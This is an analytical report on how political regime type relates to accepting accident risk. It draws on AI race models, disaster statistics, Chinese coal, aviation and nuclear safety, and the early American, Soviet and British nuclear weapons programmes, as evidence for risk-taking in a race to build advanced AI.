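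*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would risk great-power war and loss of control, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon present a model in which cooperation becomes stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

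### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of a very large disaster may not stop a race. Suppose a rival is going to deploy a dangerous AI anyway, with a 20 percent chance of ruining everyone. A state then faces the same 20 percent chance of ruin whether it waits or deploys first, but if ruin is avoided, it wins only by deploying first. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the choice, and deploying first is better even if the expected result is a net loss. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as the potential disaster gets worse. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's gains, which weakens the motive to be first.

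The key question is whether one state's restraint makes the world safer. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival's deployment brings the same danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because the winner's own precautions determine the risk and a careful state may still win. It also does in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Firms in that model race when the danger is low, slow down when it is high, and may do either when it is moderate. Tan's reasoning applies best late in a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nobody can stop it. Earlier, a state that slows down may persuade its rival to do the same, or at least avoid adding a second source of accidents.

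### Where regime type could enter

Of these models, only the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues addresses regime type. In an extension, they let states differ in how much they mind a disaster and assume that democracies mind more, because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. Races involving autocracies are then more dangerous, but this follows almost directly from the assumption and is no evidence for it. A more interesting result is that a democracy chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting. If that is right, comparing a democracy with an autocracy in the same race will understate the difference between regimes, because the democracy has already lowered its standards.

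A simple formula shows where else a difference could come from. Suppose racing cuts a state's chance of losing by Δ, and losing would cost its leader L. Racing also adds a probability p of a disaster whose total cost is C, but the leader counts only a share s of that harm. The leader gains Δ × L by racing and expects to lose p × s × C. Racing is therefore worthwhile up to a disaster probability of

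p* = (Δ × L) / (s × C).

Suppose Δ = 0.3, about what an equally matched competitor gains by racing in Roussel and colleagues' baseline case, with L = 1 and C = 10. A leader who counts all the harm (s = 1) accepts a disaster probability of up to 3 percent, and one who counts only 30 percent of it (s = 0.3) accepts up to 10 percent. But a fully accountable leader who fears losing three times as much (L = 3) accepts up to 9 percent. The numbers are invented, but whatever the values, a threefold difference in the fear of losing matters as much as a threefold difference in accountability.

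The arguments about voters, courts and newspapers mostly concern s. They imply that democratic leaders count more of the harm, at least when it falls on people who can vote and know about the danger. Secrecy would lower s in any regime.

It is harder to say which regimes have the higher L. A dictator may lose power, or worse, after a national humiliation. But a democracy that expects an autocratic rival to impose its political system after winning may fear losing more than the rival does. Rhetoric that describes second place as the end of freedom raises L, and so raises the accident risk that even a conscientious leader will accept.

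A leader's decision also depends on their belief about p. Suppose racing actually adds an 8 percent chance of disaster. A leader with a threshold of 3 percent will go ahead if advisers put the danger at 2 percent, while a leader with a threshold of 10 percent will stop if advisers put it at 12 percent. The first leader is more cautious but runs the greater risk. Officials who hide bad news can lead an autocrat to underestimate p, and the same could happen in a democracy whose experts work for the companies or laboratories that want to proceed.

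Concealment between states is a separate source of risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI, in which each pays to monitor the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frontier and the less time its rival has to respond. In the paper's illustrative case, cooperation can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about month 32, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If closed societies are harder to inspect, a closed regime could make a race more dangerous even if its leaders are not reckless.

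### When the accident would kill the leader too

A mine collapse or a contaminated village does a leader little personal harm, so s can be close to zero unless somebody holds the leader to account. But in an accident that kills everyone, even a ruler who cares about nobody else would lose everything he values, and neither propaganda nor secret police could protect him. If C stands for the worst that could happen to the leader personally, s then approaches 1 for both dictators and presidents.

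For the most extreme kind of loss of control, accountability should therefore explain little of the difference between regimes. Regimes can still differ widely in L and in their beliefs about p. If a ruler expects that losing the race would end in his own death, then L equals C for him, and p* equals Δ. In the illustration, he accepts a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, even though he counts his own death in full. This is the same as Armstrong and colleagues' case of maximum enmity. A belief that defeat means national destruction could have a similar effect on an elected leader.

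Actors who fully count their own death may still ignore everyone else's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) applies this to companies. A catastrophe would wipe out every laboratory, but each considers only its own loss, so with three equal laboratories each counts a third of the industry's loss. In the model, they get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a binding rule that served their joint interest. Most of the difference in risk comes from competition for the commercial prize, at least when the danger is high. A selfish leader who feared death would likewise accept far more risk than one who also cared about eight billion other people, and elections do not necessarily select the second kind.

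This reasoning also depends on the leader believing that the accident could harm him. A leader who expects his own engineers to keep control, or who thinks the warnings are a rival's trick to slow him down, will put p near zero, and then s and C will have little effect on his decision. Many failures of control would also be smaller. An AI system that shut down a distant province's power grid would leave the leader unharmed, and s could be as low as it is for a mine.

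## Accident statistics across countries and in Chinese industry

If democratic leaders take more of the harm from accidents into account, their countries should have fewer or less deadly accidents than equally rich autocracies. Researchers mostly test this with the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT). A research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium maintains the database, which covers more than 22,000 disasters since 1900. An event qualifies if it killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led the government to declare an emergency or appeal for foreign help. Technological disasters form a separate category, which includes explosions, gas leaks, transport crashes and collapsed buildings.

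### Wealth, corruption and competition

Wealth matters more than politics in the broadest of these studies. Tselios and Tompkins, in *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, estimated the chance that each of 224 countries would have at least one disaster in a given year between 1960 and 2016. They compared each country with itself over time so that permanent features such as earthquake zones would not distort the results. Countries became less prone to disasters as they grew richer, although the effect was weaker and less consistent for technological disasters than for natural ones. Technological disasters became more likely as population density rose, and less likely with more investment and better technology.

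The study found no detectable difference between governments of the left, centre and right. Countries that gave citizens more say, through elections and free media, recorded more natural disasters. But this is a weak test of regime type, because the scores for citizens' say begin only in 1996 and few countries change much in two decades. The study also ignores the size of disasters, so a year in which a ferry accident killed 10 people counts the same as 1984 in India, when a gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands.

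Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016), in *Gimme Shelter*, suspected that democracy protects people from natural disasters only where officials are competent. They compared 125 countries by the average number of people affected by each disaster. Voters can demand storm shelters, but a corrupt or disorganised administration may never build them. Each country therefore had a score from 0 to 10 for democracy and another for the quality of its administration, which combined low corruption, respect for the law and a capable bureaucracy.

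Taken alone, an extra point of democracy went with about 36 percent fewer people affected. Once Ahlbom and Povitkina allowed for wealth, population and administrative quality, the figure fell to about 13 percent. They then let the effect of democracy vary with administrative quality, Q. In that model, an extra point of democracy changes the logarithm of the number affected by

0.471 − 0.106 × Q.

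This means 17 percent more people affected at a quality score of 3 (about the level of Bangladesh), 15 percent fewer at 6 (about the level of Poland), and 38 percent fewer at 9. The effect changes from harmful to helpful at a score of about 4.4.

These findings all come from comparing different countries. When Ahlbom and Povitkina looked at the same countries over time, they found no effect, much as Quiroz Flores and Smith did with disaster deaths. Their measure of democracy also includes equal access to health care and education, which would protect people from disasters under any kind of government. The version of V-Dem they used had no data for Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait or Bahrain, the well-run autocracies that would have tested their theory best.

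Corruption is more directly linked to technological accidents than other failings of government are. Yamamura (2011), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, describes two ways it could cause them. Officials who sell licences let unqualified pilots and drivers work. Corrupt officials also favour new construction over maintenance because it offers more bribes, so roads and power lines decay.

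Yamamura counted technological disasters per year in 98 countries. The main estimates use one corruption index for 86 of these countries from 1984 to 2008 and another for 92 countries from 1996 to 2008. Both indexes run from 0 to 6, and a one-point improvement was associated with about 9 percent fewer disasters on the first and about 20 percent fewer on the second. Like Tselios and Tompkins, Yamamura compared each country with itself over time and controlled for income, population and the size of industry.

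This comparison leaves out regime type because the method removes whatever stays constant in a country, which usually includes whether it is a democracy. Corruption ratings could also be partly a result of disasters. If a bridge collapses and the public learns who took the bribes, experts may rate the government as more corrupt afterwards. To deal with this, Yamamura predicted each country's corruption from its legal tradition and its share of Catholics. The resulting estimates were 7 to 10 times larger, which would mean that a one-point improvement prevents more than three quarters of technological disasters. That is hard to believe, and legal tradition and religion probably also affect safety in ways other than through corruption.

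Economic competition may lower safety standards in any kind of regime. Blanton and Peksen (2017), in *Dying for Globalization?*, studied 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found that economic globalisation raised the probability of major industrial accidents. Policies that removed barriers to trade and capital had a stronger effect than trade and investment flows. They argue that such policies weaken governance and lead to violations of safety rules. Yamamura, however, found that greater openness to trade was associated with fewer technological disasters in the longer of the two datasets, perhaps because imported equipment comes with safety measures.

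*Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020) comes closer to testing how different regimes behave under pressure. Economic sanctions reduce factory activity, so there are fewer chances for accidents, but they also reduce companies' revenue, which may lead them to cut safety spending. Governments can prevent these cuts by enforcing safety rules, and the article argues, much like selectorate theory, that democratic governments have more reason to do so. It finds that accident damage rises under sanctions in non-democracies but not in democracies.

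A race also tempts companies to neglect safety, so this result is the most relevant of the cross-national findings. But it concerns how regimes respond to a shock, not how safe they are in normal times. Some of the difference may also come from the sanctions themselves, if autocracies face harsher ones than democracies. For decades, Iranian airlines struggled to buy Western aircraft and spare parts, and a shortage of parts makes flying more dangerous however strictly the government enforces safety rules.

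The largest estimated advantage for democracies is in epidemic deaths. *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* (McMann and Tisch, 2021) uses EM-DAT's records of 1,490 epidemics between 1900 and 2019. Its model predicts about 70 percent fewer deaths in the most democratic countries than in the most authoritarian ones, other things being equal. Free elections and checks on the executive by courts and legislatures accounted for the difference. McMann and Tisch did not expect freedom of expression to reduce deaths, because people can use it to spread misinformation as well as expose failures. By contrast, Sen's account of famine gives newspapers a much larger role.

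Cholera caused a third of the epidemics, and 59 percent occurred in sub-Saharan Africa, so the estimate may not apply to a new pathogen in a rich country. Most countries had too few epidemics for McMann and Tisch to compare each country with itself over time. They left out COVID-19 because death counts were still changing. Early studies of that pandemic found more deaths in democracies, while later ones found no relationship between democracy and deaths. McMann and Tisch think the early result probably reflected where the virus had spread first and which countries were reporting deaths.

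### Missing accidents

EM-DAT's compilers get their data from the United Nations, aid organisations, insurers and news agencies, all of which find it easier to work in open societies. Hidden accidents can make autocracies look safer or more dangerous, depending on what a researcher measures.

Suppose two countries each have ten accidents in a decade, nine that kill 10 people each and one that kills 200. The open country reports them all, while the secretive one hides six of the small accidents but cannot hide the large one. The secretive country's records then show four accidents instead of ten, and 230 deaths instead of 290. It seems to have 60 percent fewer accidents than the open country, but its average accident seems to kill about 58 people instead of 29.

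Studies that count disasters make secretive states look safer because some disasters there go unreported. This may explain why Tselios and Tompkins found more disasters in freer countries. Their maps show high disaster risk in New Zealand, Switzerland and Canada, and low risk in Eritrea, Turkmenistan and Syria. Studies that measure the harm from each recorded event, as McMann and Tisch do, can make secretive states look worse. Some of the 70 percent gap in epidemic deaths between democracies and autocracies could come from autocracies failing to report small outbreaks. If autocracies report outbreaks but understate the deaths, the true gap is larger than 70 percent.

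Chinese officials have a strong reason to understate accident deaths. In 2004, the central government began setting each province "death ceilings" for several types of accident, and exceeding one hurt officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that far fewer provinces finished just above a ceiling than just below it. The numbers should have been about equal if reporting were honest, so the gap suggests that officials adjusted the figures. The policy may still have saved lives. Deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials similar incentives, although those officials also had more reason to hide deaths.

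Road deaths show how large the errors can be. For 2016, China reported about 58,000, while the World Health Organization estimated about 256,000. Chinese police counted only people who died within seven days of a crash, but that explains only a small part of the gap. India, with a much freer press, reported about 151,000 deaths against an estimate of 299,000, so it missed about half of its road deaths, compared with more than three quarters in China. A larger undercount does not necessarily mean greater danger, since the same estimates put the death rate at about 23 per 100,000 people in India and 18 in China.

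Governments can also publish a death toll while hiding its causes. Chinese authorities disclosed the scale of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which killed about 70,000 people. But thousands of children had died in badly built schools, and Yamamura recounts that local officials offered parents money to sign contracts promising not to raise the matter. The central government told news organisations not to report on the schools. In Turkey, by contrast, newspapers attacked the government's emergency planning, though only after a series of disasters in the 1990s had killed people. Ahlbom and Povitkina credit that criticism with a more efficient response to an earthquake in 2003.

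### Coal mines, airlines and reactors

Several of China's most hazardous industries have become much safer while the same party remained in power, which is hard to reconcile with the view that autocracies are prone to accidents. If censorship and officials' fear for their careers prevent learning, as Drexel and Kelley argue, these industries should have stayed dangerous.

Coal mining has changed the most. According to official figures, 6,995 miners died in 2002 and 333 in 2018, while output more than doubled. Deaths per million tonnes fell from about 4.9 to 0.09. The government closed thousands of small mines, where many of the deaths had occurred, and moved production to larger, mechanised ones. Concealment can't account for a fall this large, though mine officials had reason to hide deaths. Even if they had reported every death in 2002 and hidden half of those in 2018, deaths would still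 have fallen by about 90 percent.

China's rate in 2018 was still about five times that of the United States, where more coal comes from surface mines, which are safer. The earlier figures are also unusually clear evidence of risk acceptance, because leaders knew that thousands of miners were dying every year and for a long time accepted it in return for cheap energy. The miners, many of them poor rural migrants, had little power to object.

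China's civil aviation had a poor safety record in the early 1990s. A crash near Xi'an in 1994 killed 160 people. But Chinese airlines flew about 100 million hours without a fatal crash between August 2010 and March 2022, when a China Eastern airliner dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. American officials reportedly concluded from the flight data that someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into the dive. If so, the crash doesn't count as an accident for this report. Three years later, the Chinese regulator had still not published a full explanation. An airline industry can evidently become very safe under a government that discloses little, but outsiders then have trouble learning from its failures.

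Many observers expected nuclear power to go worse. In August 2011, weeks after the Wenzhou rail collision, a Carnegie Endowment commentary warned that China was building reactors the way it had built its railways, by importing key technologies in exchange for market access. China had bought reactors from France, Canada, Russia and the United States and also designed its own. The commentary called this mixture extremely dangerous because the country had no standard design on which to train operators and build experience.

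After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, the government had already suspended construction of new nuclear facilities for 15 months, as Dialogue Earth's *Public fears check Chinese nuclear* describes, and then published a safety audit and a new safety plan. Chinese news coverage of nuclear power shifted from mostly construction to accidents and safety. The accident feared in the commentary has not happened. By official accounts, no Chinese power reactor has had an event at level 2 or above on the international scale, which runs from 1 to 7.

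Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether one country is safer than another, so smaller failures are better evidence. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, collects indicators of its members' performance, including unplanned automatic shutdowns, the availability of safety systems, radiation doses to workers and leaks from nuclear fuel. The Chinese government reported in 2019 that more than 80 percent of its reactors' indicators were better than the world median. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that China "often leads the world in a lot of these metrics". Operators supply the figures, but inspectors from other countries' plants visit regularly and would probably notice a reactor that kept shutting down.

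China's record on disclosure is mixed. In a statement reproduced in China Daily's *Nuclear Safety in China*, the government promises to release information on incidents and accidents promptly. Yet in June 2021 CNN, not the Chinese authorities, broke the news that fuel rods were leaking at the Taishan plant in Guangdong. The French company that helped build the plant had asked the US government for permission to send technical help. Chinese regulators then said that about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged and that the plant was operating within its limits.

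Taishan is also a rare case where two companies used to different rules judged the same leak. The French utility EDF, a part-owner that runs reactors in France and knew this design, said in July that under its own rules it would have shut the reactor down to examine the problem. The Chinese operator kept it running until the end of that month and then shut it down. The leak harmed nobody and stayed within legal limits, but with the same information, EDF would have accepted less risk.

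### Peer pressure in private

Ding and Li's 2026 study of nuclear power, civil aviation and chemicals develops the explanation behind Ding's doubts about disaster amnesia, which is that industry associations exert private pressure. The aftermath of Fukushima fits this explanation. A meltdown at a Japanese company's plant stopped construction in China and led Germany to close several reactors, so every operator had a reason to worry about the worst-run plant anywhere.

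WANO sends teams of experienced engineers to each plant. They watch the staff at work, compare it with the best practice elsewhere and give a confidential report to the company's managers. A plant manager in Guangdong can therefore hear harsh criticism without the newspapers or, perhaps, a rival official in Beijing learning of it. Similarly, the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' global trade body, makes a regular safety audit a condition of membership, and an airline that fails can lose business with its partners.

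Sen's argument requires bad news to reach people who can punish the government, while Ding and Li's only requires it to reach competent people who have a reason to act.

It is hard to separate the effect of the associations from everything else that nuclear power and aviation have in common. In China, a handful of state-owned companies run all the reactors and three large groups carry most of the air passengers, so regulators can watch them closely. Foreign manufacturers supply much of the equipment and train people to use it. Senior leaders also pay attention, since they fly on the airliners and know that a meltdown would be a national humiliation. Any of these could make an industry safer without an association.

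By contrast, few of those conditions hold in China's chemical industry. It has thousands of companies, many of them small and dependent on local officials, and accidents are far more frequent. An explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, killed 78 people in 2019. Customers cannot easily tell a careful producer from a careless one, and few people abroad stop buying chemicals because a Chinese factory has exploded.

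An industry association is not enough by itself. Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry's trade association, was meant to improve environmental performance. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members improved no faster than other companies. The association had no effective way to punish members that did nothing. If Ding and Li are right, the pressure has to come from peers who can see inside a plant and who will suffer if it fails.

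China has responded to chemical accidents with heavier state control. New rules require companies to identify plants capable of a major accident and to calculate the risk to people nearby. In 2019, the authorities in one province closed nine chemical parks and 579 companies. An autocracy can order such closures faster than most democracies, where owners would take the government to court. But China used this power only after a series of deadly accidents.

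### Wenzhou, Tianjin and Bhopal

Different failures can produce similar entries in a database, as two Chinese disasters and one Indian disaster show. A train collision in Wenzhou killed 40 people in 2011. A warehouse at the port of Tianjin exploded in August 2015. In Bhopal, a pesticide plant owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, on the night of 2 December 1984.

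| | Wenzhou, China, 2011 | Tianjin, China, 2015 | Bhopal, India, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40 | 173, including 8 missing | At least 3,800, and several times more by many estimates |
| What people in charge knew | The railway ministry had approved signalling equipment without proper tests | Local officials had let a company store dangerous chemicals illegally | Company inspectors and a local journalist had warned of a serious leak |
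| Who bore the risk | Rail passengers | Firefighters, port workers and nearby residents | Mostly poor people living beside the plant |
| Pressure to cut corners | A drive to build the world's largest high-speed network quickly | Profit, and officials' ties to the owners | Financial losses at the plant |
| What followed | An inquiry blamed 54 officials, and trains ran more slowly | Courts jailed 49 people, including officials | A new environmental law, and light sentences 26 years later |

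The Wenzhou inquiry blamed the crash on a design flaw in a signalling device and the ministry's careless approval of it. Lightning damaged the device, which then showed an occupied stretch of track as clear, and a train ran into another that had stopped there. Officials were in such a hurry that they never found out how large the danger was, so they seem not to have weighed it and accepted it. They still accepted a kind of risk, because they chose to skip the tests.

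Tianjin fits Yamamura's account almost exactly. The warehouse's owners got approvals through connections and bribes, and at times the company handled hazardous goods without a licence. The rules required a kilometre between such a warehouse and the nearest homes, but thousands of people lived closer. Nitrocellulose, a flammable material, dried out in the summer heat and caught fire, setting off about 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. About 100 of the dead were firefighters, and the first crews to arrive did not know what the warehouse contained. This was a failure of local government, and nothing suggests that leaders in Beijing had knowingly accepted the risk.

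Bhopal is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the case for democracy. India was a democracy, and Rajkumar Keswani, a journalist in Bhopal, began publishing warnings about the plant in 1982, after a leak had killed a worker. Opposition politicians raised the subject in the state assembly, where a minister replied that there was no danger. When the disaster happened in 1984, the refrigeration unit that should have kept the chemical cool was switched off, and other safety equipment was out of service or could not cope with the leak.

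Nobody with the power to close the plant had a strong enough reason to act on the warnings. The plant provided jobs, and the people in danger were poor and did not know which chemicals it used. India's factory inspectors were also few and badly equipped. Ahlbom and Povitkina's model would predict this outcome in a democracy with a weak administration. Responsibility also extended to the United States, a rich democracy, because Union Carbide owned just over half of the subsidiary and its own inspectors had found serious faults at the plant in 1982.

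### Inferring rare catastrophes

Deaths in coal mines and on roads are common enough to produce reliable trends, but catastrophes in a technology race would happen very rarely or only once. A clean record proves little when accidents are that rare, as nuclear power shows. The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with severe accidents at three plants (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). That is about one accident every 6,700 reactor-years, so a country could run its reactors for decades without a severe accident even if they were no safer than average.

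Chinese reactors have run for a little more than 600 reactor-years without a severe accident. At the world average rate, one would expect 0.09 severe accidents in that time, and the chance of having none would be 91 percent. If China's reactors were ten times as dangerous as the average, one would expect 0.9, and the chance of having none would still be 41 percent. The record is good evidence that China's nuclear industry is not extremely dangerous, but very weak evidence about whether it is safe or rather dangerous.

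Data on small failures help only if the same weaknesses also cause large ones, and often they don't. In April 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work, when it exploded and killed 11 people. Handrails and hard hats had protected workers from everyday injuries but did not help the crew control the well. Similarly, WANO's indicators show much about how carefully staff run a reactor on a normal day but little about whether its sea wall is high enough.

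The statistics also don't separate competence from willingness to take risks. Suppose one government approves 10 dangerous projects, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster because its engineers are excellent, and another approves 2 projects, each with a 5 percent chance. Both should expect 0.1 disasters. Accident counts could not show that the first government approved five times as many dangerous projects, or that the second accepted five times as much risk in each.

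The Chinese evidence shows that a one-party state can operate complex technology very safely, and that a government can go from one of the worst safety records to one of the best without changing its political system. This is strong evidence against the claim that autocracies cannot learn from accidents. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they would take greater risks in a race, because mines, airlines and power stations do not have to finish ahead of a rival. An airline loses little by buying a new aircraft slightly later, and a safe airline attracts more passengers.

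High-speed rail came closest, since the railway ministry wanted the fastest trains and the largest network in the world. After the Wenzhou crash, the government cut top speeds from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour and suspended approval of new lines. The network grew to about 40,000 kilometres over the next decade without a comparable crash. As with the nuclear freeze, the delay cost money and reduced prestige somewhat, but no foreign rival stood to gain a lasting advantage from it.

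## Nuclear production, testing and reactors

Unlike China's mines and airlines, the builders of the first nuclear weapons had rivals to beat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all built theirs in secret, so their history is relevant to the claims that democracies accept less accident risk and that secrecy removes this difference.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction across the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as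 he recalled in an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Emil Konopinski then studied the question more thoroughly at Los Alamos. The best-known version of his analysis, which he wrote with Teller and Cloyd Marvin, dates from 1946. It compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast-moving electrons radiate energy away. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the burning dies out. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would fuse far more readily than was likely. The losses were still larger, although the margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures that no planned bomb could produce in enough air. In a conclusion that the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes on his blog Restricted Data, they still called further work "highly desirable"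 because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Compton would have stopped the first bomb test, Trinity, if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure, since Konopinski's analysis contains no probabilities. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. Bethe thought that Compton had made up the figure and that Buck had misunderstood him. But Compton never corrected her account, so Kent infers that he did consider a risk of about three in a million the most that was acceptable.

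About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Compton also told Buck that Nazi slavery would be better than the end of mankind. In the terms of the race models, he thought a global catastrophe much worse than losing, and so would accept only a tiny probability of it.

Very few people took part in the decision. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no sign that the scientists raised the question with civilian leaders. He told The Real News Network that none of them took their fears about the bomb to Congress or the public. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did hear Enrico Fermi jokingly taking bets at the test site on whether the world would end. Germany, the rival that had started the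 race, had already surrendered, but the timetable still discouraged delay. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that a postponement would have sent President Truman into talks with Stalin at Potsdam without knowing whether he had a working bomb.

The question came up again before an underwater test in 1946. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked weak to an outsider. His letter reached Groves, but Wellerstein could not establish whether it changed anything.

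Hitler had faced a similar question, according to the memoirs of his armaments minister, Albert Speer. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the possibility that the earth might burn under his rule. Speer is not a reliable witness, and Germany gave up on a bomb mainly because it would have taken too long. Soviet leaders never had to decide, because American tests had settled the matter before the first Soviet bomb in 1949. The United States, a democracy, was the only country whose scientists went ahead despite some remaining doubt, and its voters knew nothing about it.

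### Plutonium at Hanford and Mayak

The United States began making plutonium in 1944 at Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington state, and the Soviet Union began in 1948 at Mayak, in the southern Urals. At both plants, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The process released radioactive iodine gas and left a highly radioactive liquid.

The historian Kate Brown, who compares the two plants in her book *Plutopia*, said in an interview for Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017) that each had released about 350 million curies of radioactivity, almost four times as much as Chernobyl, and mostly in normal operation rather than accidents. Physics World gives her book's estimate as at least 200 million. Such totals are a poor measure of harm because they add together very different substances. Columbia Riverkeeper (2026), an environmental group, puts the radioactivity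 in Hanford's discharged cooling water at about 110 million curies, mostly from substances that decay quickly.

The effect of haste is clearer in iodine releases. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so nearly all of it decays if operators wait before dissolving the fuel. A quarter remains after 16 days of cooling, compared with about 0.04 percent after 90 days, so dissolving fuel at 16 days releases roughly 600 times as much.

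During the rush to build the first bombs, Hanford cooled its irradiated fuel only briefly before processing it. The site released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947, according to ACHRE, the committee that President Clinton appointed to investigate secret radiation experiments. Hanford's health physicists knew that iodine was the most immediate hazard, but they did not yet know that people would take in most of it through cows' milk. After the war, advisers to the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) concluded that the wartime degree of risk was "no longer appropriate". By 1949 longer cooling and new filters had cut daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak. The public did not know about the iodine, so the managers of this closed programme reduced the risk without public pressure once they were no longer in a hurry.

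The Soviet bomb soon gave US officials a reason to relax their safety rules again. In December 1949 the US Air Force wanted to practise detecting plutonium plants from a distance, so Hanford dissolved fuel after only 16 days of cooling and left the filters off. The experiment, known as the Green Run, released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131. The winds differed from the forecast, and contamination on nearby vegetation reached 400 times the level that officials then thought safe for livestock.

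Mayak took greater risks for longer. It processed short-cooled fuel for many years, according to *Plutopia*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Brown. She told Northwest News Network for *Twin Atomic Cities* (2013) that Soviet officials had a fairly good idea of what Hanford was doing, and believed that if the Americans cut corners on waste, they had to do so too. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts this response when a rival cuts corners, except that here an autocracy was copying a democracy.

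When Mayak ran out of storage tanks, it poured highly radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the total at 2.75 million curies, 95 percent of it released between March 1950 and November 1951. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023) report in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* that more than 30,000 people lived in villages along the river at some point in the following decade. They drank the water and washed in it, and nobody told them about the waste. Soviet doctors later examined them every year without explaining why. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* describes one analysis that attributed about 40 percent of 50 leukaemia deaths to the radiation.

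Hanford kept most of its equivalent waste in underground tanks, some of which later leaked. Its workers were also much safer. Around 1950, workers in Mayak's main plants received an average of about 1 sievert a year, enough to cause radiation sickness if received all at once. The average at Hanford was less than a hundredth of that. According to Brown, Soviet managers compared the plant to a battlefront, where some people had to die.

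The two plants were more alike in whom they put at risk. Both gave the dirtiest jobs to temporary workers, who took the evidence with them when they left. Mayak used prisoners and soldiers, and Hanford used soldiers and migrant workers, many from minorities. Permanent staff lived in subsidised towns with good schools and had strong reasons to keep quiet. Brown found one whistleblower at Mayak in four decades, a KGB agent, and none at Hanford before the 1980s.

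The timing of each plant's worst shortcuts fits a race better than it fits regime type. They came when American officials feared in 1944 that Germany was ahead, and when Soviet officials knew in 1949 that they were behind. But Hanford's officials were not always careful when the United States was ahead. In 1954, during a large expansion, the plant's manager, Herbert Parker, warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing. Officials worried about public relations and about revealing how much plutonium they were making, and for years they did not warn anglers.

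### Kyshtym and Windscale, 1957

In 1957, two serious accidents happened within eleven days of each other, one in an autocracy's closed programme and the other in a democracy's. On 29 September the cooling system of a waste tank at Mayak failed and the tank exploded, spreading about 2 million curies of radioactivity across the countryside. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because Mayak's own town was not on any published map. Soldiers moved people out of the worst-hit villages within ten days, but by then, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, residents had received 0.65 to 1.3 gray (a gray is about a sievert for this kind of radiation). Residents of some other villages waited up to 250 days to be moved. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people in all and did not tell them what had happened.

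On 10 October 1957 workers discovered a fire in a reactor at Windscale, the British plutonium plant on the coast of north-west England. The fire released roughly 20,000 curies of iodine-131. Within days the authorities banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, and later widened the ban to about 500 square kilometres. The public therefore learned of the danger in time to avoid much of it. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, nevertheless refused to publish the full report of the official inquiry, partly because he feared the Americans would think Britain too careless to be trusted with nuclear secrets. The full report came out in 1988. Later estimates suggest the fire caused between 100 and 240 cancers.

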